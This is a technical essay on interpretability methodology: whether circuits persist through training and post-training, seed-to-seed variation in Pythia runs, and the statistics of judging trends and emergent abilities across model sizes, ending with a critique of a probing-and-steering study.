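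To tell these strategies apart, the researchers replaced the labels with 0 and 1 at random, which made the memorised labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose well above chance and later fell back, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same set-up had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, so it missed the decline. Most of the new runs lasted up to 50 million steps. Accuracy also declined in deeper models. Penalising large weights reduced the decline and may have prevented it.

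Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined a two-layer version. By the end of training, the model used memorised labels, but only if the right label appeared somewhere in the sequence. The induction heads in the second layer had barely changed, but heads in the first layer had switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one, which changed what the second layer did. When the researchers put the second layer's final weights into earlier checkpoints, the models behaved almost as before, except at the very start of training. Tracking only the weights of the second-layer heads would therefore have wrongly suggested that the mechanism had survived.

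These results suggest that two strategies compete within the network and share some of its parts. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, show that fading can occur without competing circuits. They studied kernel machines, which make predictions from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs and so cannot form circuits at all. Each prompt gave examples of a linear relationship, drawn from a limited set of *T* training relationships. The best solution for the training data is a weighted average:

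prediction = (*w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₜ*p*ₜ) ÷ (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₜ), with *t* = *T*

Here each *p* is the answer that one training relationship would give, and its weight *w* shrinks rapidly as that relationship's fit to the examples in the prompt worsens. This solution memorises the training set and fails on new relationships. But its simplest terms alone come close to fitting a line to the prompt's examples, which also works on new relationships. Kernel machines learn simple terms first, so as the number of training examples grows, they generalise for a while and then memorise.

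Turnbull and Simon also trained transformers and, as their theory predicts, substantially delayed memorisation by removing the more complex statistics from the training relationships. This shows that fading doesn't require competition between circuits, but such competition may still occur in transformers, where Singh and colleagues found the heads that changed.

There is less evidence of fading in language models trained on ordinary text. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) reports one case in Pythia-1.4B. On a syllogism task with unseen tokens, accuracy rose sharply and then fell below chance, while accuracy with common tokens became nearly perfect. The broader measure of in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues used stayed level until the end of training. Averages over ordinary text may hide a loss that affects only rare inputs, so a test for fading should include inputs on which memorised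 answers fail.

### After pretraining

Most deployed models go through supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Many also go through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards. Some developers now release a checkpoint after each stage, so researchers can test whether a mechanism survives that stage.

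Even the last part of pretraining can change a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed the IOI circuit in OLMo-2-1B. The model trained on about 4 trillion tokens of general text, then on 51 billion tokens of selected data while the learning rate fell. From 9 billion tokens to the end of the first stage, the circuit scored 50 to 70 per cent on a measure of how much the model depends on it. After the second stage, it scored 9 to 13 per cent. The model's accuracy on the task also changed, and other heads may have become able to compensate, so the circuit may still exist. Researchers who compare a first-stage checkpoint with a fine-tuned model could easily attribute this drop to fine-tuning, so the comparison should start from the last checkpoint before fine-tuning.

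The most thorough test of persistence is in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. A model that can answer a multiple-choice question correctly may switch to a wrong answer if the user adds a hint such as "I think the answer is B." Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) traced this behaviour through the post-training of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2. They searched five models for the attention heads responsible. In three of them, restoring the outputs that eight heads had without the hint reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the switches. Doing the same with random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8 per cent.

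Those heads were already present before post-training. Copying some of the heads' weights from the base model into the fine-tuned model hardly changed the fine-tuned model's behaviour. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, was enough to make it follow hints in a chat. Reinforcement learning then made hints more influential in 12 of 13 comparisons with the preceding checkpoint.

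To find out how, Gupta and colleagues ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. For hints like the one above, this moved the hint's influence 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other checkpoint's level. In Tulu-3, some of the first random sets of layers worked just as well, apparently because they included a layer with one of the main heads. New random sets that excluded such layers had little effect. This is good evidence of a shared mechanism for multiple-choice questions, but the same heads played only a modest part when models wrote free-form answers.

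The study also shows how prompt format can distort a comparison of models before and after post-training. Most base models answered few questions correctly in a chat format, so they had few right answers to abandon. In that format, post-training seemed to make four models abandon right answers more often. When the researchers used plain text, which both base and post-trained models can read, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four.

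Other studies suggest that supervised fine-tuning changes circuits more than reinforcement learning does. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct kept more of its original circuit after reinforcement learning on science questions than after supervised fine-tuning. But the model also improved less on the new task with reinforcement learning, so a fair comparison would evaluate the two methods at equal improvement. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) rebuilt circuits every 100 steps of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning added many new attention heads to the circuits, and most of them stayed. During reinforcement learning, the number of newly active heads rose and fell with the reward.

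The Olmo 3 checkpoints allow a cleaner test. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists 13 of them at 7 billion parameters. Some went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, while six went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. A researcher could run the same functional score, ablation and random-head baseline on both groups. If the finding rests on a probe, it helps to test each checkpoint with both the base model's unchanged probe and a newly trained one. If only the old probe fails, the information is probably still there in a different form. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that these two measures changed differently during post-training.

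## Repeating the test over random seeds

Suppose a researcher finds a circuit in Pythia-410M but not in Pythia-160M. The difference may be due to size, or it may be no greater than the difference between any two runs of the same size. One run at each size isn't enough to tell which, because it doesn't show how much runs of the same size vary.

Using the same seed at both sizes doesn't solve the problem, because the starting weights that one seed produces at different sizes have no meaningful relation to each other (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025). The main Pythia runs use seed 1234 at every size, according to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025). They do share their data order, which removes one source of variation.

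### What a seed changes

In Pythia's extra runs, a new seed changes the starting weights, the data order, and how documents are packed into batches. *PolyPythias* reports that the training program shuffles the documents before packing them into sequences of 2,049 tokens. A new shuffle puts different documents next to each other and splits them at different points, so each run trains on sequences that no other run uses.

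The six 160M runs that vary only the starting weights or only the data order should separate these causes, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the files don't match this description. The three "data-seed" runs start from Pythia-160M's weights, but their data orders differ from those of the full-seed runs they were supposed to match. The three "weight-seed" runs share both Pythia-160M's starting weights and its data order, so they are imperfect repeats of one run. They still ended up about as far from Pythia-160M as the data-seed runs did, which suggests that even small disturbances can separate two runs. Researchers should therefore compare the step-0 files before using these runs to measure the effect of starting weights.

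### What fifty Pythia runs show

With the original models included, there are ten runs at each of the five sizes from 14M to 410M. *PolyPythias* found that runs of the same size usually reach similar accuracy but often disagree on individual questions. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If two models choose each of four options equally often, they agree on 25 per cent of questions by chance, so a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5 per cent. The researchers suspect that kappa peaked early because all the runs began with the same wrong default answers. The later disagreement doesn't prove that the runs use different mechanisms, since a small model is often nearly undecided between two answers.

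*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that five runs at each model size gave to every possible next token. The runs became more alike until about step 256, while they were learning how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context. After that, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again, but runs of the smallest finished about as far apart as they had started. Runs agreed more on common words than on rare ones, so testing a mechanism that handles rare words may require more seeds.

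The timing of learning was more consistent. *PolyPythias* trained probes for seven linguistic properties, such as part of speech and sentiment. At every model size, probe scores began to rise near step 1,000 and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000. *PolyPythias* describes steps 10,000 to 100,000 as the critical phase, when most improvement happens. This is doubtful, because benchmark accuracy fell during this period at every size except 410M.

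In two of the ten 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, the loss spiked during training and accuracy dropped suddenly. The researchers used statistics of the weights to sort each run's checkpoints into five states. The normal runs passed through the states in order, while these two left the usual path and later returned to an earlier state. They left the path long before their accuracy fell, but the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final performance reliably. Fehlauer and colleagues included seed 3 in their sample, so they may have underestimated how similar normal 410M runs become.

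*PolyPythias* flagged a run as an outlier if its accuracy on any of four tasks was more than two standard deviations from the average for its model size. With ten runs, this rule can never flag both of two low runs on the same task, because together they increase the standard deviation too much. Dividing each run's distance from the median by the typical distance from the median avoids this problem.

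Researchers should decide which runs to exclude before they look for the mechanism, because a broken model can look deceptively easy to interpret. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) did this with eight runs that used the same ordinary recipe and differed only in starting weights and data order. Five reached a perplexity of 19.0 to 19.7 (lower is better), and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The study excluded those three on quality alone, before measuring how interpretable any of the models were, but still reported their results.

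Individual heads vary more across seeds than overall performance does. Bali and colleagues trained each of their two-, four- and eight-layer designs 50 times, and each design the size of GPT-2 small five times. They matched every head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. When they searched the whole model, most of the best matches were still in the same or a nearby layer. Heads in the middle layers are therefore the least likely to have a close counterpart in another run, which is another reason to compare circuits by function. Trott also found that where heads form varies more across seeds than when they form.

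### Abilities that appear in only some runs

A run can also fail to develop an ability at all. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested all ten runs at each of the five sizes. In their repetition task, the model reads the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and should continue with 9. A run succeeded if "9" was its most likely next token at the end of training. The researchers then looked for the earliest checkpoint where this happened.

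Some of the smaller models never learned the task, and the others learned it at very different times. All ten runs succeeded at 160M and at 410M, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to the starting weights, but the runs also differ in data order and packing. At 14M and 31M, the original model may also have trained on the deduplicated Pile, depending on when they downloaded the model.

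The ten out of ten result at 410M comes from a single prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues compared several prompts for the same task, they kept only the runs that got every prompt right, which left seven at 410M. Their IOI result also depends on how they define success. They report that most runs near the size of GPT-2 small cannot do IOI, whereas Tigges and colleagues found a working circuit in Pythia-160M. Baherwani and colleagues required "Mary" to score higher than every other token, while Tigges and colleagues required only that it score higher than "John".

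To find out what changed when a run learned a task, they compared the first checkpoint that succeeded with the one just before it:

1. Run the later checkpoint on the prompt and record each head's attention pattern.
2. Run the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, replacing one head's attention pattern with the later one and leaving everything else unchanged.
3. Rank the heads by how much this raises the probability of the right token, leaving out heads that have only moved their attention towards the first token.
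4. Replace the patterns of the top 16 heads together.

Patching these heads recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and patching more heads recovered more. So the earlier checkpoint could already do much of the remaining computation and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. But the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, which makes some improvement likely. Choosing heads on one prompt and patching them on another would be a stricter test. The top heads for different prompts overlapped more than expected by chance in all seven of those 410M runs. The overlap averaged 23 per cent, against 5 per cent for random heads, but ranged from 7 to 46 per cent.

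### How an average can hide a split

Zhao and colleagues studied the same kind of variation with many more runs. They trained small transformers to add numbers, on sequences of length up to 35, and tested them at length 40. They did 200 runs at each size, and at many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of successes and one of failures. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

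No run succeeded below a minimum size. Above it, the share of runs that succeeded rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A single run at each size can therefore show a sharp threshold that does not exist and put the minimum size much too high.

They found a similar split in a pretrained model. Training many large models from scratch would cost too much, so they made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced the last attention layer and output weights of each with different random values, and continued training them. Multiple-choice questions made up 10 per cent of the training data. Some copies scored near zero because they did not give answers in the right format, while others scored at least 25 per cent, the level of random guessing. The 1.5B model consistently scored around that level or above. This method imitates new seeds without full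 retraining, but all the copies share their lower layers, so it will miss variation in circuits that form there.

To see how an average hides a split, suppose that a head scores 0.9 for induction in runs where the mechanism forms and 0.1 in runs where it doesn't. If *p* is the share of runs in which it forms,

average score = 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)

| Model | Share of runs with the mechanism | Average score | Score in any one run |
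|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 0.18 | 0.1 or 0.9 |
| Second | 40% | 0.42 | 0.1 or 0.9 |
| Third | 70% | 0.66 | 0.1 or 0.9 |
| Largest | 100% | 0.90 | 0.9 |

The mechanism is equally strong wherever it forms, but its average strength rises steadily with size because it forms more often at each larger size. With only one run at each size, there is an 18 per cent chance that a larger model will lack the mechanism when a smaller one has it, which would look like a reversal of the trend. One of the faulty 410M runs could mislead in the same way if it were the only run at that size.

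Even when results are averaged over many runs, a trend with model size can appear to reverse. In a counting task with 250 runs at each size, Zhao and colleagues found that widening the model first lowered average accuracy and then raised it. Accuracy among the successful runs kept improving, so the dip came from a fall in the share of runs that succeeded. It is therefore best to plot every run as a separate point and report the success rate separately from the average score of the successful runs.

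### How many runs are enough

Ten successes in ten runs are weaker evidence than they seem. If a fraction *f* of all runs fail, the chance of ten successes in a row is (1 − *f*)¹⁰. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Even at 160M and 410M parameters, up to about 26 per cent of runs might fail the repetition task. The same calculation gives the upper limit for other numbers of runs.

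| Runs, all successful | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

For the seven 410M runs that got every prompt right, the corresponding limit is a failure rate of 61 per cent.

Ten runs at each of two model sizes can detect only large differences in the odds of success. If all ten large models succeed and six of the ten small ones do, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. If only five of the small models succeed, the figure is 3 per cent.

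For a score that varies smoothly, the uncertainty in the difference between two averages is *s* × √(2/*n*), where *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *n* is the number of runs at each size. This is 1.4*s* with one run and 0.45*s* with ten. Three runs may be enough to show a very large effect, but they give a poor estimate of *s* and can easily miss a failure that affects one run in five. There is little reason to stop at three with Pythia, because all ten runs are public and the models are small enough that Trott analysed 36 of them on a laptop.

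Some of the variation between runs comes from the measurement. A new sample of prompts can change the circuit found in a single model, as Méloux and colleagues found, and Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) show in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that rewording the prompts can too. To separate this noise from real differences between runs, a researcher can measure each run on several samples of prompts, using the same samples for every run:

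variance between runs ≈ variance of the runs' average scores − (variance between samples within a run ÷ number of samples)

Suppose the runs' averages have a standard deviation of 0.05, while scores within a run have a standard deviation of 0.08 over four samples. Sampling error then adds 0.08²/4 = 0.0016 to the variance of the averages. The variance between runs is 0.0025 − 0.0016 = 0.0009, so their standard deviation is 0.03. Without the correction, the researcher would overestimate this standard deviation by two thirds. The calculation relies on the samples' errors being independent between runs. If some samples are harder for every run, the researcher should subtract their effect first.

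### When there is only one run

EleutherAI has released no extra seeds for the five Pythia sizes from 1B to 12B. A partial substitute is to measure how much a score varies between checkpoints late in training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 models of 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between late checkpoints also varied more between runs, both when the runs differed in starting weights (R² = 0.82) and when they differed in data order (R² = 0.86).

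This shows which measurements are noisy, but not that the two kinds of noise are equally large. Nobody has established that the relationship holds for circuits. A researcher could check it on the five smaller Pythia sizes by computing the ratio of the two kinds of noise for the score in question. If the ratio is stable from 14M to 410M, it gives a rough estimate for 1B and above. But variation between checkpoints can't reveal that some runs succeed and others fail, because a run that has settled into one outcome may never show the other.

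There are other ways to get more evidence:

- **Use another set of models.** Heineman and colleagues released their 20 models, so a researcher can repeat a test at 1 billion parameters. *PolyPythias* also lists ten public GPT-2 runs, at 124 and 355 million parameters, with 600 checkpoints each.
- **Use the deduplicated Pythia models.** They provide a second run at each size, once the researcher has checked the files. If the two runs agree, that is some evidence that the finding is robust. If they disagree, the cause could be the data or chance.
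- **Train extra seeds only where the conclusion depends on them.** *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used single runs for most of its experiments, because those at 3 billion parameters alone took about a trillion tokens. It then trained two more seeds per method for the one 3B setting that its conclusions relied on most.

If a circuit in Pythia-6.9B passes a causal test, that single run is enough to show that a model of that size can learn it. It doesn't show that 6.9B models usually learn the circuit, and the circuit's absence from one run wouldn't show that they can't. A difference between the single runs at 2.8B and 6.9B also can't be attributed to size if it is no larger than the differences between seeds at smaller sizes. For example, Tigges and colleagues observed that the 6.9B and 12B models learned IOI slowly, but there was only one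 run at each size. Size may be the reason, but establishing that would take more runs.

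## Judging whether a trend across sizes is convincing

Suppose a functional score rises steadily from Pythia-70M to Pythia-2.8B. The cause could be size, luck, or a measure that works differently in larger models. A trend is convincing if it meets six criteria:

- Someone predicted its direction before measuring it.
- It rests on enough sizes.
- It is larger than the variation between seeds.
- The measure means the same thing at every size.
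- Interventions show a causal effect, so the evidence is more than a correlation.
- A fit to some of the sizes correctly predicts a size left out of it.

### What six sizes can show

The four correlations between model size and circuit size that Tigges and colleagues reported cover models from 70M to 2.8B, a range that contains six Pythia sizes. A p-value is the chance of a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, if size made no difference. For a positive correlation *r* between two normally distributed quantities at six sizes, it is

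*p* = 1 − 1.5*r* + 0.5*r*³

| Task | Correlation | p-value | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.90 | 0.015 | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| IOI | 0.72 | 0.11 | −0.22 to 0.97 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.72 | 0.11 | −0.22 to 0.97 |
| Gendered pronoun | 0.60 | 0.21 | −0.41 to 0.95 |

Only the greater-than result passes the usual threshold of 0.05, which requires a correlation of at least 0.81. It would still pass with five sizes (p = 0.04). But a researcher who runs four tests should use a stricter threshold. The simplest correction lowers it to 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125, which even the greater-than result narrowly misses.

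That doesn't mean circuits stay the same size. If the true correlation were 0.72, a study of six models would find a significant result only about a third of the time. All four correlations are also positive, although they come from the same six models, so one odd model could affect all of them. In raw parameter counts, the 2.8B model accounts for 62 per cent of the variation in model size, and it is the model with the faulty files. Using the logarithm of the parameter count spreads the influence more evenly across the models.

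Another simple test is to check only whether the scores come out in the predicted order. If size made no difference, every order would be equally likely, so the predicted order would occur by chance 1 time in 24 with four sizes and 1 time in 720 with six.

| Sizes | Chance of a perfect order | Chance of at most one neighbouring pair swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 50% |
| 4 | 4.2% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 4.2% |
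| 6 | 0.14% | 0.8% |

These odds hold only if the researcher predicted the direction. If either a rise or a fall would have counted, the odds double, so a perfect order over four sizes has an 8 per cent chance of occurring by luck. Trying several scores also raises the odds. With ten unrelated scores and four sizes, the chance that at least one follows the predicted order perfectly is 35 per cent.

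Extra seeds make each point more precise. If runs of the same size have a standard deviation of *s*, and there are *n* runs at each size, then

uncertainty in the slope = *s* ÷ √(*n* × *S*)

where *S* is the sum of the squared distances of the sizes from their average, on a logarithmic scale. For the five Pythia sizes from 14M to 410M, *S* is 1.33. With one run at each size, the total change over that range must be about 2.5*s* to reach twice its uncertainty. With ten runs, 0.8*s* is enough.

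However, 50 runs at five sizes still provide only five sizes to compare. All ten 410M runs have the same depth and learning rate, so any effect of those choices remains in their average. It's therefore safer to test a trend with one average per size than with all 50 runs treated as independent.

Even the shape of a trend can depend on the seed. When Zhao and colleagues followed each seed across model sizes in their counting task, accuracy rose almost in a straight line with one seed and jumped with another.

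### Counts, shares and ceilings

Whether circuits grow with model size can also depend on how circuit size is measured. Pythia-70M has 54 components (48 heads and 6 MLPs), and Pythia-2.8B has 1,056. Suppose a circuit has 20 components in the small model and 100 in the large one. The count has risen fivefold, but the circuit's share of the network has fallen from 37 to 9 per cent. A claim that "circuits grow with size" has to specify whether it refers to the count, which measures how much a researcher has to explain, or the share, which measures how concentrated the computation is.

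Logit differences have a similar problem, because a model that is more confident overall tends to have larger ones. Dividing them by the gap between the model's scores on normal and corrupted inputs helps. A measure that is already near its maximum in the smallest model can't show much improvement across sizes. For example, a probe that is 99 per cent accurate in that model has almost no room to improve in the others.

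### How scoring can create or hide a jump

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. If mechanisms appear this way, a trend fitted to small models won't predict them. But *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that some reported jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

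Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent. For an answer of *L* tokens,

chance that the whole answer is right = *p*^*L*

average number of wrong tokens = *L* × (1 − *p*)

The table shows four models whose accuracy per token rises in equal steps, on answers of five tokens.

| Model | Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Wrong tokens on average |
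|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| Third | 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| Largest | 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The third column seems to show an ability appearing in the larger models, while the fourth shows steady progress. A small test set exaggerates the contrast. On 100 questions, the smallest model has a 78 per cent chance of getting none right, in which case it would look unable to do the task.

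Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. Accuracy on whole answers jumped with size, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly, and with more test questions even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that two all-or-nothing scores accounted for over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities others had reported. They also created jumps on purpose in image models, for example by counting an image as reconstructed only if the error was below a cut-off.

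"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also suggests that some jumps may be flukes, because researchers can search so many combinations of task, score and model family. The paper puts the number of combinations at about a million. Its own figures (220 tasks, 40 scores and 10 families) multiply to about 90,000, which is still enough that some jumps could appear by chance.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted some of their results on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 1 to 10 per cent looks as large as a rise from 10 to 100 per cent. They also note that counting wrong tokens treats 2724 as nearly correct when the answer is 9724. Both objections are fair, and they show that the choice of measure or axis can hide a jump as well as create one.

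But one of the survey's examples fits Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation. On three-digit addition, accuracy was 1 per cent at 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. If each answer has three digits and errors are independent, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of these figures: 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. The next table gives each rise per tenfold increase in size.

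| Interval | Rise in accuracy per tenfold increase in size | Rise in accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6B to 13B | 21 percentage points | 0.64 |
| 13B to 175B | 64 percentage points | 0.44 |

Progress on whole answers became three times as fast, while the implied progress on single digits slowed. This calculation is rough, because some answers have four digits and tokens aren't always digits, but it largely explains why progress on whole answers sped up.

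Other jumps are harder to attribute to the choice of metric. Berti and colleagues' survey describes a study by Du and colleagues, who trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and found that jumps on two multiple-choice benchmarks remained when they scored the probability of the right answer. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text and found sharp thresholds in model size for memorising them, even when they measured loss. The survey's French-to-English translation example is weaker because it was scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU can fall sharply when the error rate rises slightly.

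The split that Zhao and colleagues found between successful and failed runs also appears under continuous measures. In one experiment, nearly all the runs had zero accuracy, but their losses fell into separate groups. Sun and Wang found no sharp jumps on 12 benchmarks in two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 public models. But pooling models from many developers would smooth out jumps that happen at different sizes in different families, so this is weak evidence about any one family.

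Circuit studies can make the same error. The IOI circuit has three main steps. If a study counts the circuit as present only when all three pass a cut-off, it could report a sudden appearance even if each step strengthens gradually. Plotting each step's continuous score next to the pass rate helps detect this. If the jump appears only in the pass rate, the cut-off probably created it.

### Reading and steering in six Pythia sizes

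*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, September 2026) tests whether a model becomes steerable along a direction as soon as a probe can read information from that direction. Xun fixed the models, measures, thresholds and decision rules before collecting the main data. The tests covered six Pythia sizes from 160M to 12B, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000, on four families of tasks. One family tests a simple contrast between answers. Another adds distracting cues, a third sets the answer against something the model already tends to say, and the fourth introduces a related but wrong pattern.

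Xun took three measurements in each case:

1. **Reading.** A probe tries to read the target variable from the residual stream. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
2. **Answering.** The same kind of score shows how well the model's own logits separate the right answers from the wrong ones.
3. **Steering.** Xun adds a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction and measures the change in the right answer's lead over its closest rival. The comparison is with random vectors of the same length, added at the same place.

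The probes scored at least 0.99 at every size from step 1,000 on. The effect of steering was within two standard deviations of the random average in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Xun concludes that models become readable long before they become steerable, and that the gap remains in larger models.

Xun's preregistered test for an effect of size was inconclusive. The slope of onset against the logarithm of size was +0.24, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.60 to +0.87, so onset could increase or decrease as models grow. A separate test of development over time found a clear direction in three of the six sizes, but one of those results met the criterion by less than a hundred-billionth. Xun rightly followed the rules and claimed no scaling law.

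The data don't show that larger models fail to close the gap. The analysis found no trend across six sizes, but the interval for the trend runs from −0.72 to +0.44, so the gap could still shrink or grow with size.

Xun also reports that the models' own answers improve later in training at larger sizes. The published scores for four sizes don't show this clearly.

| Model | Step 1,000 | Step 16,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 64,000 | Step 143,000 |
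|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.647 | 0.583 | 0.607 | 0.665 | 0.711 |
| 2.8B | 0.534 | 0.687 | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.968 |
| 6.9B | 0.569 | 0.775 | 0.875 | 0.877 | 0.896 |
| 12B | 0.524 | 0.662 | 0.752 | 0.815 | 0.909 |

The 6.9B model passes 0.8 by step 32,000. The 2.8B and 12B models pass it only by step 64,000, and the 1B model never does.

Five of the 48 steering results fell outside the random range. By chance alone, about two would, and there would be five or more about 7 per cent of the time. The single positive result, in the 12B model at step 8,000, is therefore unremarkable, and Xun is suitably cautious about it. The four negative results are more interesting because they all come from steps 1,000 and 2,000, where all 12 scores are negative. If the scores were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of all 12 being negative would be 1 in 4,096. They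 aren't independent, since the models share their training text and tasks, but steering early in training probably did push answers slightly the wrong way.

The length of the edit may explain this. Xun used the same length at every size and checkpoint, but in the 12B model, the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training. An edit of length 1 was therefore 26 times the typical value at step 1,000 and less than half of it at the end. The early edits may have pushed the model far outside its normal range. Xun tried several strengths and found little response to any, which makes it less likely that the later edits were too weak. Still, scaling each edit to the typical value at that checkpoint would give a fairer comparison.

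The same growth in activations undermines the proposed explanation that later layers respond less and less to the direction. Xun divides the effect of the edit by the typical size of the activations along that direction. If an edit of length 1 always had the same effect, this ratio would fall as the activations grew, even though the later layers' response hadn't changed.

Measurements also become less precise as models get larger. The noise floor, here the typical effect of a random edit, rises from 0.004 in the 160M model to 0.033 in the 12B model. The largest steering effect in the study was 0.016, four times the noise floor at 160M but only half of it at 12B. A null result in the largest model is therefore much weaker evidence than one in the smallest. These figures are also hard to reconcile with the positive result at 12B, because an effect half the size of the noise floor shouldn't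 stand out by 2.5 standard deviations. Perhaps the two calculations average over different numbers of prompts. The noise floor should be recalculated on the same averages as the effects before it is used to compare sizes.

Several other limits matter:

- **No untrained model.** The first checkpoint comes after 2 billion tokens of training. A probe might score nearly as well at step 0, if the wording of the prompts gives the answer away.
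- **A partly circular ordering.** Xun reports that reading came first in all 11 cases of one type. But the study defines that type by the order in which its milestones appeared, so the result adds little.
- **Narrow tasks and edits.** The tasks are simple contrasts between answers, and each edit changes one place along one direction. With a different method, Ravulapalli and Chadha corrected 80 per cent of Pythia-1.4B's errors on another task at step 8,000.
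- **A weak replication.** Xun repeated the study on two sizes of OLMo 2 and found the same pattern in a weaker form. The rules set in advance allowed no verdict stronger than "weak" with fewer than three sizes.

One preregistered trend was positive. Larger models were harder to move away from answers they already favoured, with an interval for the slope from +0.0006 to +0.29. The lower end is so close to zero that a small change in the data could make the interval include zero.

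In these tasks, a probe that reads a variable almost perfectly often gives a direction that is useless for steering. So a trend in probe accuracy across sizes shouldn't count as a trend in what the models use.

### Predicting a size left out of the fit

The cleanest trend in Xun's study is in the noise floor, which rises with each increase in model size across all six sizes. A perfectly ordered trend can therefore come from the measuring method.

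A straight line fitted to the logarithms of size and noise floor for the five smaller models predicts a noise floor of 0.0286 at 12B, 13 per cent below the measured 0.0328. This close match is weak evidence for the trend, because 0.0286 is also the value at 6.9B, so assuming no change from the previous size would have done equally well. The 95 per cent interval for the prediction is also wide, running from about 0.009 to 0.096, and almost any plausible result would have fallen inside it. A line fitted only to the four models up to 2.8B predicts 0.018 at 12B, little more than half the measured value.

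A useful way to test a trend is to fit it without the largest models, record a prediction and its interval for those models before measuring them, and compare the prediction's error with that of a simple rule, such as assuming the value stays the same as at the largest size used in the fit. Predicting a left-out middle size is an easier test, because the models on either side limit how wrong the prediction can be.

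The speed at which Pythia models learn IOI shows how such a test can fail. The 6.9B and 12B models were about as slow as the 160M model, although extending the pattern from 160M to 2.8B would have put them among the fastest.

### Beyond the largest tested model

From 70M to 12B parameters is a range of 2.2 powers of ten. A model with a trillion parameters lies another 1.9 beyond that, so a prediction for it nearly doubles the range. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a prediction makes this look safer than it is:

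uncertainty = *s* × √(1 + 1/*k* + *d*² ÷ *S*)

Here *k* is the number of sizes, *d* is the distance from their average size on a logarithmic scale, *S* is the sum of squared distances as before, and *s* is now the typical distance of the points from the line. For the eight Pythia sizes from 70M to 12B, the uncertainty is 1.2*s* at 12B and 1.8*s* at a trillion parameters. It grows by only half because the formula assumes that the line stays straight, which nobody has checked.

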